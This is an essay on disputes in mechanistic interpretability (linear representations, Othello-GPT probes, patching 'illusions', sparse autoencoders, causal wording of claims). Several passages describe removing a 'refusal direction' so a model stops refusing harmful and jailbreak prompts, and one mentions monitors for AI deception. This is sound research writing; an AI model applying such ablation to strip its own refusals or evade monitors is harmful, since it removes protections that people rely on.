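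Even after the meaning of the word is settled, the factual question of whether networks ever break Olah's rules remains. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists circles among the counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, along with a recurrent network that stores the positions of tokens in concentric layers, like an onion. The recurrent network is a more serious problem for Olah's rules because if the length of a vector indicates a token's position, it can't also indicate how strongly a feature is present.

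It is also unclear whether a circle is one feature or several features that happen to form a circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) built a network where the answer was known. Its input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage, and it had to compress this input into 1,000 dimensions and then recover it. Each word had its own direction by design, but the directions for the twelve months still formed a circle when plotted in the two dimensions where they varied most.

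The circle of months came from the text, where how often two months appear together follows the calendar. A network with limited space can save some by giving related words similar directions, so that "December" helps it recover "Christmas".

The number of dimensions also affects how a network arranges features. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on twelve artificial features with the same kind of circular correlation. With fewer than six dimensions, the networks arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, they used pairs of opposite directions. With twelve, each feature had its own direction and the circle disappeared.

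A circle in the activations isn't enough to show that a model represents the months as a single feature. The evidence is better if the model also calculates with the circle, as Engels and colleagues found. Olah suggests looking for continuity too. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, it is more natural to think of the days as one continuous feature than as seven separate ones.

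The word "linear" has other meanings that this exchange didn't sort out. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch says he soon gave up trying to decide whether the hypothesis was true and tried to work out what it meant. He counts at least three meanings in the literature.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows why the differences between steering vectors and probes matter. Researchers add a steering vector to an activation, while they use a probe to measure one. Both are lists of numbers, and they could even be the same list.

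A steering vector and a probe are different kinds of thing, and whether their lists of numbers match depends on the units used to describe the layer. Suppose both are (1, 1), and we change the units by doubling the first coordinate of every activation. The steering vector becomes (2, 1), because it is a difference between activations. The probe has to become (½, 1) to give the same readings. For example, the activation (3, 4) becomes (6, 4), and the probe's reading is 7 both before the change (3 + 4) and after it (½ × 6 + 4).

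Yao and colleagues find a related problem in the work on refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who added a vector to the activations and also removed the vector's direction from them. The vector's length mattered when they added it but not when they removed its direction. Both interventions worked, but treating them as evidence for a single "refusal direction" requires assuming that they concern the same object.

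### The board in Othello-GPT

Kenneth Li and colleagues labelled Othello pieces black and white, and found that linear probes could not read the board in Othello-GPT. Their paper, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), concluded that the model stored the board non-linearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compared those labels with "mine" and "yours", defined from the point of view of the player about to move, and found that linear probes could read the board with the new labels.

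| Probe | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8%.

A little algebra explains the gap. For a square with a piece on it, let $c$ be +1 if the piece is black and −1 if it is white. Let $t$ be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Let $r$ be +1 if the piece is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Then

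$$c = r \times t$$

If the model stores $r$ and $t$ along separate directions, a linear probe can read either. But it can't recover $c$, because it only adds up weighted activations, and $c$ requires multiplying $r$ by $t$. A non-linear probe can approximate the multiplication, so it appears to find a non-linear representation of colour.

When Nanda and colleagues used these directions to flip a piece, the model's predicted moves averaged 0.10 errors, judged against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, based on their non-linear probe, averaged 0.12 errors.

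Nanda and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the earlier ones, which is true of the measurements. Stated without the word "linear", one paper reports that a weighted sum of activations can't separate black from white, and the other that a weighted sum can separate "mine" from "yours". But the conclusion that the model stored the board non-linearly went further than the measurements and was misleading about the model. Correcting it took different labels and a new probe, which a new definition couldn't have supplied, so the dispute was partly about the word and partly about the model.

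Nanda and colleagues also give a hypothetical case that no probe would settle, in which a model of the physical world calculates gravity and has a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. This is a non-linear representation of distance but a linear representation of distance squared, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. People who agree about what the neuron stores and how the model uses it have no factual disagreement left.

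### Whether a patch can be an illusion

A more heated argument began over activation patching, in the version that replaces only the part of an activation along a chosen direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from a run with activation $h'$ into a run with activation $h$ gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that this can seem to locate information in a place the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network with one input $x$ and three hidden units:

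$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The output ignores $h_1$. It would respond to $h_2$, but that unit is always zero. So only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

Suppose $x$ is 1, and we patch in values from another run where $x$ is 5. Patching $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 5), and the output changes to 5, as expected.

Now we patch along (1, 1, 0) instead, after scaling it to length 1. The activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5) differ along this direction, but only because $h_1$ differs. The patch then moves $h_1$ and $h_2$ by equal amounts, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. For any other input $x'$, the patch gives

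$$y = 2 \cdot \frac{x' - x}{2} + x = x'$$

The output changes exactly as if $x$ had changed, but it does so through a unit that is silent on every real input.

Ablation along the same direction would be misleading too. Removing the component along (1, 1, 0) from the activation (1, 0, 1) gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. But setting both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to zero leaves the output at 1.

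Makelov and colleagues call a result an interpretability illusion if a patch works by combining a direction that doesn't affect the output with one that is normally dormant. The patch does control the output, but the illusion is the conclusion that the network normally stores the information in the combined direction.

They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, where the model has to pass on a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. They used training to search for directions that would switch this signal. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, and how often it made the model predict the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

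| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| A direction in an MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The direction in the MLP layer had a much larger effect than the whole layer did, which is suspicious. Many directions in these layers don't affect the output. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 3,072 neurons but writes into a space of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect.

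Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the method for finding such directions, rejected the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They described the results as "simply discoveries about distributed representations".

Wu and colleagues object mainly to a test that Makelov and colleagues used to detect illusions. The test keeps only the part of a direction that affects the output, and checks whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues applied it to $h_3$, which everyone agrees is the genuine direction in the small network. The output depends on activations along (0, 2, 1), and the part of $h_3$ along that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, not 5, so by this test $h_3$ seems to be an illusion too.

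This calculation depends on leaving the vector short. If we rescale it to length 1, the patch gives the full 5, but then (1, 1, 0) passes the test too. If we leave both vectors short, (1, 1, 0) gives 2.6 and looks more genuine than $h_3$. Either way, the test can't separate the two directions in this network.

Makelov and colleagues had already conceded in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in their small example, because rotating the hidden layer can let (1, 1, 0) take over the role of $h_3$. They argue that real transformers are different, because a similar rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. This defence seems reasonable, though it assumes that the boundaries between components are meaningful.

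Without the word "illusion", the two sides agree on a lot, though they still disagree about GPT-2. Both accept the arithmetic of the patch, and Wu and colleagues also expect such directions to be common in MLP layers.

One disagreement is about whether the MLP layer has no role in the task or contains two subspaces that carry the signal but normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues think it more likely that the layer has no role, partly because they found similar directions after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. Wu and colleagues say that a well-supported case of such cancellation would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure.

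The two groups also disagree about whether there is much of an effect to explain. Wu and colleagues regard switching 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the preference score can halve when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often carry the same signal, so three effects of about 50% would together switch the answer.

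This dispute was therefore only partly about the meaning of a word. Chalmers suggests numbering the meanings in such cases. A patch is an "illusion₁" if it works through a normally inactive path, and an "illusion₂" if it misleads someone about how the network normally works. In the small network, the patch along (1, 1, 0) is clearly an illusion₁. It is an illusion₂ only for a person who uses it to infer where the information normally flows. Researchers usually patch activations to make that inference, so the warning from Makelov and colleagues is a good one even for people who dislike the word "illusion".

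### Whether sparse autoencoders "work"

In 2025 several teams reported that SAEs did worse than simpler tools. *AxBench*, by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared methods for steering two Gemma 2 models and for detecting concepts in their activations. Prompting was the best way to steer. The difference between average activations, a much simpler method than an SAE, was among the best ways to detect a concept. SAEs weren't competitive at either task.

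*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues, compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. The SAEs gave no consistent advantage, even in conditions where they might be expected to help, such as having few examples or unreliable labels. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ordinary linear probes were better than SAEs at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and it made SAE research a lower priority.

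Some researchers replied that the comparisons had used SAEs badly. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov pointed out that the latents that respond to a concept in the input are often not the ones that affect the output. When they kept only latents with a strong effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods. This objection is factual, because it concerns how well SAEs do the same job.

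Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues replied differently in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). They argued that the negative results mostly concern concepts that researchers had chosen beforehand, while the positive results concern finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for. For example, a researcher who wants to know what distinguishes headlines that people click on can use a probe to test whether humour matters, while an SAE can suggest possibilities the researcher hadn't considered.

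The distinction makes the probes' success less surprising. If examples are already labelled "harmful" and "harmless", it makes sense to train a probe on them, and an SAE may not have a latent that matches the concept.

If we ban the word "work", the question of whether SAEs work splits into more specific claims, such as "a linear probe detects harmful intent better than SAE latents do" and "an SAE can suggest concepts that the researcher hadn't considered". Both can be true, so people who had these different uses in mind were partly disagreeing about the meaning of the word.

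But the distinction doesn't resolve all of the disagreement. The steering results of Arad and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be useful for acting on known concepts after all. Showing that SAEs can discover things is also not enough, because simpler methods might discover the same things. Kantamneni and colleagues tried using SAEs to find misleading correlations and poor-quality data, tasks that are closer to discovery. The SAEs looked promising at first, but simple alternatives gave similar results.

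The verdict here is mixed, and the factual part is still open.

### What the disputes cost and how they ended

An older debate concerned attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a model takes from each token, which people often presented as explanations of the model's answers. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace objected in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that very different weights could often give the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that whether attention explains an answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and they proposed other tests. In 2020 Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg urged researchers to separate faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how a model reached its answer, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. Attention weights can be plausible without being faithful. This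 distinction can settle the verbal part of the dispute, and experiments can then investigate how faithful the weights are in a particular model.

The argument about circles was probably the easiest of these disputes to settle. Olah gave a clearer definition within months, and Engels and colleagues accepted it and changed their title. The wider confusion about "linear" has been harder to clear up because so much work now refers to the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues found five papers up to 2022 that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", and 612 by December 2025. Many cite the hypothesis to justify using probes, SAEs or steering vectors. A result about one layer or one kind of feature may not support using those methods on others, even if every paper uses the same phrase.

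The dispute over Othello-GPT lasted less than a year, from the first paper to the second. During that time, Othello-GPT looked like evidence that a model could represent the world accurately in a form that linear tools couldn't read. A new probe and a successful intervention ended the disagreement.

Nobody has fully settled the argument about patching, but it produced useful advice. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where they think illusions are less likely, and checking a direction by more than its effect on the output. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. Researchers can follow both recommendations without agreeing on whether to call anything an illusion.

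Misunderstanding "work" may do more harm than misunderstanding the other words, because people use it when deciding what to fund and what to study. DeepMind's team had good reasons for its decision, since it had measured SAEs on tasks it cared about. But someone who hears only that "SAEs don't work" might also stop using them for discovery, which those experiments weren't mainly designed to test. If people hear only that SAEs do work, they might use one to monitor a model for harmful requests when a linear probe would catch more of them.

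## How to state an interpretability claim so that its assumptions show

Several of these disputes might have been shorter if the original papers had stated exactly what they measured and which alternatives they couldn't rule out. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to do this routinely, using the language of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. Anyone making a claim about a network's internals should name:

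- the quantity they are trying to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand;
- the interventions the claim covers, such as removing a direction at one layer;
- the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart.

The evidence identifies a quantity if every explanation that fits the evidence gives that quantity the same value. New kinds of experiment can rule out some of these explanations. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal which is which, but a magnet will.

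Labeling a direction "honesty" means little unless researchers also report which examples they compared to find it. If the honest replies in a dataset are also the formal ones, a direction that separates them from the dishonest replies could stand for honesty or formality.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Joshi and colleagues illustrate them with refusal.

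| Level | Question | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | The model represents refusal here |
| 2. Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism |
| 3. Counterfactual | The model answered this harmful prompt. What change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

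In symbols, with $h$ for the activations and $y$ for whether the model refuses, the three levels concern

$$p(y \mid h), \qquad p\big(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h})\big), \qquad y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0)$$

The "do" means that the researcher sets the activations to $\tilde{h}$ instead of letting the network compute them. The last expression is the output that one particular prompt $x_0$ would have had. Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher one.

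Correlation doesn't settle what an intervention would do. It is harder to see what a counterfactual adds to an intervention, but *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) has a simple example. Suppose $X$ and $U$ are fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and nobody can see $U$. One machine outputs $Y = U$. Another outputs 1 if $X$ and $U$ differ and 0 if they match. Both machines output 1 half the time whatever value someone gives $X$, so setting $X$ can't distinguish them. They differ in the counterfactual, because if $X$ had been different on a given run and $U$ the same, only the second machine's output would have changed.

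Suppose $X$ was 0 and $Y$ was 1, so $U$ was 1 in either machine. If $X$ had been 1 instead, the first machine would still have output 1, but the second would have output 0.

This example works only because $U$ is hidden, and a neural network has nothing like $U$. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that the input and the intervention together determine the network's activations and outputs. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see what would have happened. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the researcher can reuse the random seed.

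Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary patching can't support counterfactual claims, because these need a causal model of how the variables interact. That seems too strict for a claim about one activation in one run, since the network itself can serve as the causal model. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) treats networks this way, with the input as the outside cause and each neuron's formula as a causal equation. Joshi and colleagues' warning is more convincing for a claim like "if the model had thought the user was a child, it would have refused", because nobody knows exactly which activations to change to test it.

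None of the three levels is enough to determine whether something is *the* mechanism. In the small network that copied a number along two paths, we knew the result of every intervention, and there were still two minimal circuits.

### How often the wording goes too far

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method supported. The figure fell to 47% when they stopped counting cases that depended only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit".

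These figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main judgements, with some human checking. When seven language models classified the same claims using a fixed set of instructions, the share each one flagged ranged from 34% to 66%. A strongly worded claim can also be true. For example, one of the papers claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, and several other groups had replicated its findings.

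Even Joshi and colleagues classify "encodes" inconsistently. Their instructions for annotators treat "the model encodes X" as a level 3 claim, but their checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as level 1.

### From what matters to what it does

Causal levels help us state how strong a claim is, but not what a part of the network does. Hu and colleagues offer some principles, drawn mostly from neuroscience, for describing what a part does.

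Hu and colleagues recommend treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. Researchers will find latents if they use an SAE and heads if they patch attention heads, partly because those are the units they chose to look for. To test the choice, Hu and colleagues suggest checking the neighbouring levels. If one neuron seems to track refusal, a researcher can check whether the rest of the layer still carries that information without it. If the pattern seems to involve a whole layer, the researcher can check whether a few neurons could account for it.

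A clear claim also distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. A part is relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, while its role is the operation it performs. Suppose removing a direction stops a model from refusing harmful requests. The direction might record that a request is harmful, carry the decision to refuse, or just make the model begin with "I'm sorry". Any of these roles would explain the result.

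The two interpretations of the direction lead to different predictions about other experiments. If the direction records harm, the model should also get worse at saying which requests are harmful. If it only produces the apology, the model should still refuse when somebody forces it to begin with a different word. Researchers should therefore state which role they mean, work out what else should change, and check that other things stay the same.

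Knowing what each part does doesn't show how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. Activity in both halves of a motor area predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern didn't recover before the wait ended. It seems either half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that neither half was important.

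The last principle is to look for what stays the same across seeds, tasks and models, and then to reconsider the choice of unit. For example, if individual latents change between training runs but the space they cover doesn't, the space may be the better thing to explain.

### Rewriting "we found the refusal feature"

In this invented example, researchers write in a paper, "we found the refusal feature". They have 500 harmful and 500 harmless English prompts. They average the layer 14 activations on prompts the model refuses, subtract the average on prompts it answers, and call the resulting direction $v$.

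| Invented result | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe along $v$ predicts refusal with 96% accuracy on new prompts of the same kind, and 70% on borderline ones | Refusal can be read from layer 14 along $v$, much less reliably when it is unclear whether a request is harmful |
| Removing $v$ lowers refusal of harmful prompts from 94% to 12%, while removing a random direction lowers it to 93% | Removing $v$ at layer 14 greatly reduces refusal on prompts like these |
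| The model answers 200 jailbreak prompts, but refuses 120 of them when rerun with $v$ added | Adding $v$ at this strength would have caused a refusal on 120 of these 200 prompts |
| A second direction, from other prompts, has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with $v$, and removing it lowers refusal to 15% | At least two rather different directions have this effect |
| Without $v$, the model still calls 91% of the harmful requests harmful when asked, compared with 93% before | The model doesn't need $v$ to recognise harm when asked about it |

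In the main dataset, nearly all refused requests are also harmful, so the probe may be detecting harm rather than refusal. Its lower accuracy on borderline prompts is a reason to suspect this.

For the removal experiment, the estimand is the change in the refusal rate:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid do(\text{remove } v)] - \mathbb{E}[R] = 0.12 - 0.94 = -0.82$$

Here $R$ is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and the average is over harmful prompts of this kind. Averaging over a different set of prompts would give a different claim. Asiaee makes the same point about the choice of interventions.

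Asiaee also gives formulas for the uncertainty. If the 500 prompts are a random sample and the researchers chose that number in advance, the 95% margin of error on the 12% is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 500}} \approx 0.06$$

or six percentage points. If they watch the results come in and stop whenever they like, this margin is no longer valid. Asiaee's simplest correction widens it to about 13 points, though a more complicated method does better.

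The second direction rules out the word "the". It doesn't show that the model has two refusal mechanisms, because both directions could be partial views of one larger subspace. The paper's main claim could now read:

> Removing one direction at layer 14 lowers the share of harmful English prompts that this model refuses from 94% to 12%. The model can still classify the requests as harmful. At least one other direction has a similar effect, and the experiments didn't cover other languages.

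This is a duller announcement, but another team could check every part of it.

### Other ways to be clearer

A writer can also define words so that they assume almost nothing, as Joshi and colleagues do when they call any subspace a feature. But every layer then has infinitely many features, so finding one is no achievement. Separate names, such as "latent" for a dictionary entry, are probably more useful to readers, but like broad definitions, they don't show how good the evidence is.

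In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies and conclude that different claims need different tests. A few chosen examples are weak evidence for a latent's label. Correct predictions on new texts are better evidence, and the best evidence includes texts designed to expose errors in the label. A claim about a latent's part in a mechanism needs interventions, with checks for other pathways and for errors that the SAE itself introduces.

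Those errors are easy to overlook. If researchers edit a latent and put the SAE's reconstruction back into the model, they also delete everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. To avoid this, they can add only the change they intended to make:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $D$ contains the decoder directions, and $z$ and $z'$ are the latents before and after the edit.

Whether a latent is useful depends on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss one study that removed information about a text's language to improve multilingual search, and another that tried to strengthen this information so that a model would reply in a chosen language.

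Even "the model needs this feature" may be a claim about one kind of dictionary. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that respond to a single word. Removing them significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of the 208 layers tested across different models and SAEs. But the results differed between families of SAE, even on the same model. With one family, the word nearly always returned to near its old rank. The paper also includes a table listing the models, layers and type of evidence behind each claim, a format other papers could easily copy.

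In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (2026) go further and propose requiring a numbered list of assumptions, a practice they borrow from economics. For activation patching, the list would include the assumption that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Researchers would have to test at least one assumption and explain what would happen to their conclusions if it were false.

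Lin and Liu found no section of this kind in ten well-known papers, though six discussed some of their assumptions. They report the same result for a set of 30 papers, but this evidence is weaker because the annotators saw only those papers' titles, abstracts and publication details.

They consider the objection that interpretability is engineering, not causal science, and reply that engineers can avoid the requirement by not making causal claims, which seems fair. They also admit that authors might fill the section with boilerplate, and their answer works only if reviewers can spot it.

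A model might also use concepts for which people have no word. Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to invent words for them, and cite Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023), who extracted concepts from AlphaZero that helped chess grandmasters improve. A new word avoids the misleading associations of "honesty" or "deception", but others can use it only if its inventor supplies examples or a test.

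### What the word "gene" did for biology

Strict definitions can also do harm if they come too early. Elhage and colleagues worried about this with "feature", and the history of biology gives their concern some support.

The Danish biologist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909. He wanted a word for whatever in the reproductive cells affects an organism's traits, without any theory of what it was. The Nature Institute's *The Gene* quotes his description of the word as "completely free of any hypothesis". That was an exaggeration, because anyone using the word still assumed that there was something in the cells to find.

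Leaving the rest open was productive. Soon afterwards, Thomas Hunt Morgan noticed that fruit flies inherited some traits together more than half the time, but not always. This suggested that the genes lay in a line and that close neighbours were less likely to be separated. His group used these frequencies to map the genes' order and relative distances, decades before anyone knew that genes were made of DNA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene* calls it a paradox that refusing to speculate about genes made it possible to investigate them. According to the encyclopedia's 2004 version of *Gene*, geneticists have never had a generally accepted definition of the gene.

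This is a good argument against making everyone agree on what a feature is before they do more experiments, but a weaker one for the way people use "feature" now. Johannsen said what he was leaving open, and breeding experiments gave biologists a shared way to test claims about genes. Biologists also limited their causal claims to what they could justify. Since most genes affect many traits and many genes affect each trait, they claimed only that a difference in a gene made a difference to a trait, which is much like saying that removing a direction changes refusal. Also, the success of one vague word doesn't show that vague words usually help, because the unsuccessful ones are easier to forget.

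Causal language also has assumptions. It doesn't specify whether variables should be neurons, directions or something else, so a paper could complete every item on a checklist and still use a poor unit of explanation. Causal language separates interventions from counterfactuals, but *Causality in the human niche* (2025) calls the practical importance of that separation largely an open question. It seems reasonable to let researchers use loose words while they explore ideas and to ask for precision when they report a result.

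### Whether success is enough

A pragmatist might say that the wording hardly matters if a method works. Philosophers such as William James and John Dewey held that the meaning of an idea lies in the difference it makes in practice. On this view, two explanations that lead to the same predictions and interventions would be equivalent. DeepMind's interpretability team similarly judges methods by their success at well-chosen tasks.

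Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in real use. They point to probes built on SAE latents, which did badly when the data changed.

Pearl and Elias Bareinboim studied when a causal result carries over to new conditions, which they call transportability. Suppose that 90% of the harmful prompts in the invented experiment were direct requests and 10% were framed as fiction. Removing $v$ lowered refusal by 86 percentage points on the direct requests and by 46 on the fictional ones, which gives the average of 82. If real users send equal numbers of each, the expected effect is

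$$0.5 \times 86 + 0.5 \times 46 = 66$$

This calculation assumes that the effect on each type of request stays the same and that users don't send any new types. Stating these assumptions lets readers know what to check.

A pragmatist could accept all of this and respond by testing the method on more fictional requests. Joshi and colleagues agree that extensive testing partly solves the problem, and they haven't yet shown that their framework can predict failures. Testing is probably enough for a tool whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. It is much less reassuring for a monitor meant to catch rare deception, because researchers may have no real examples to test it on.
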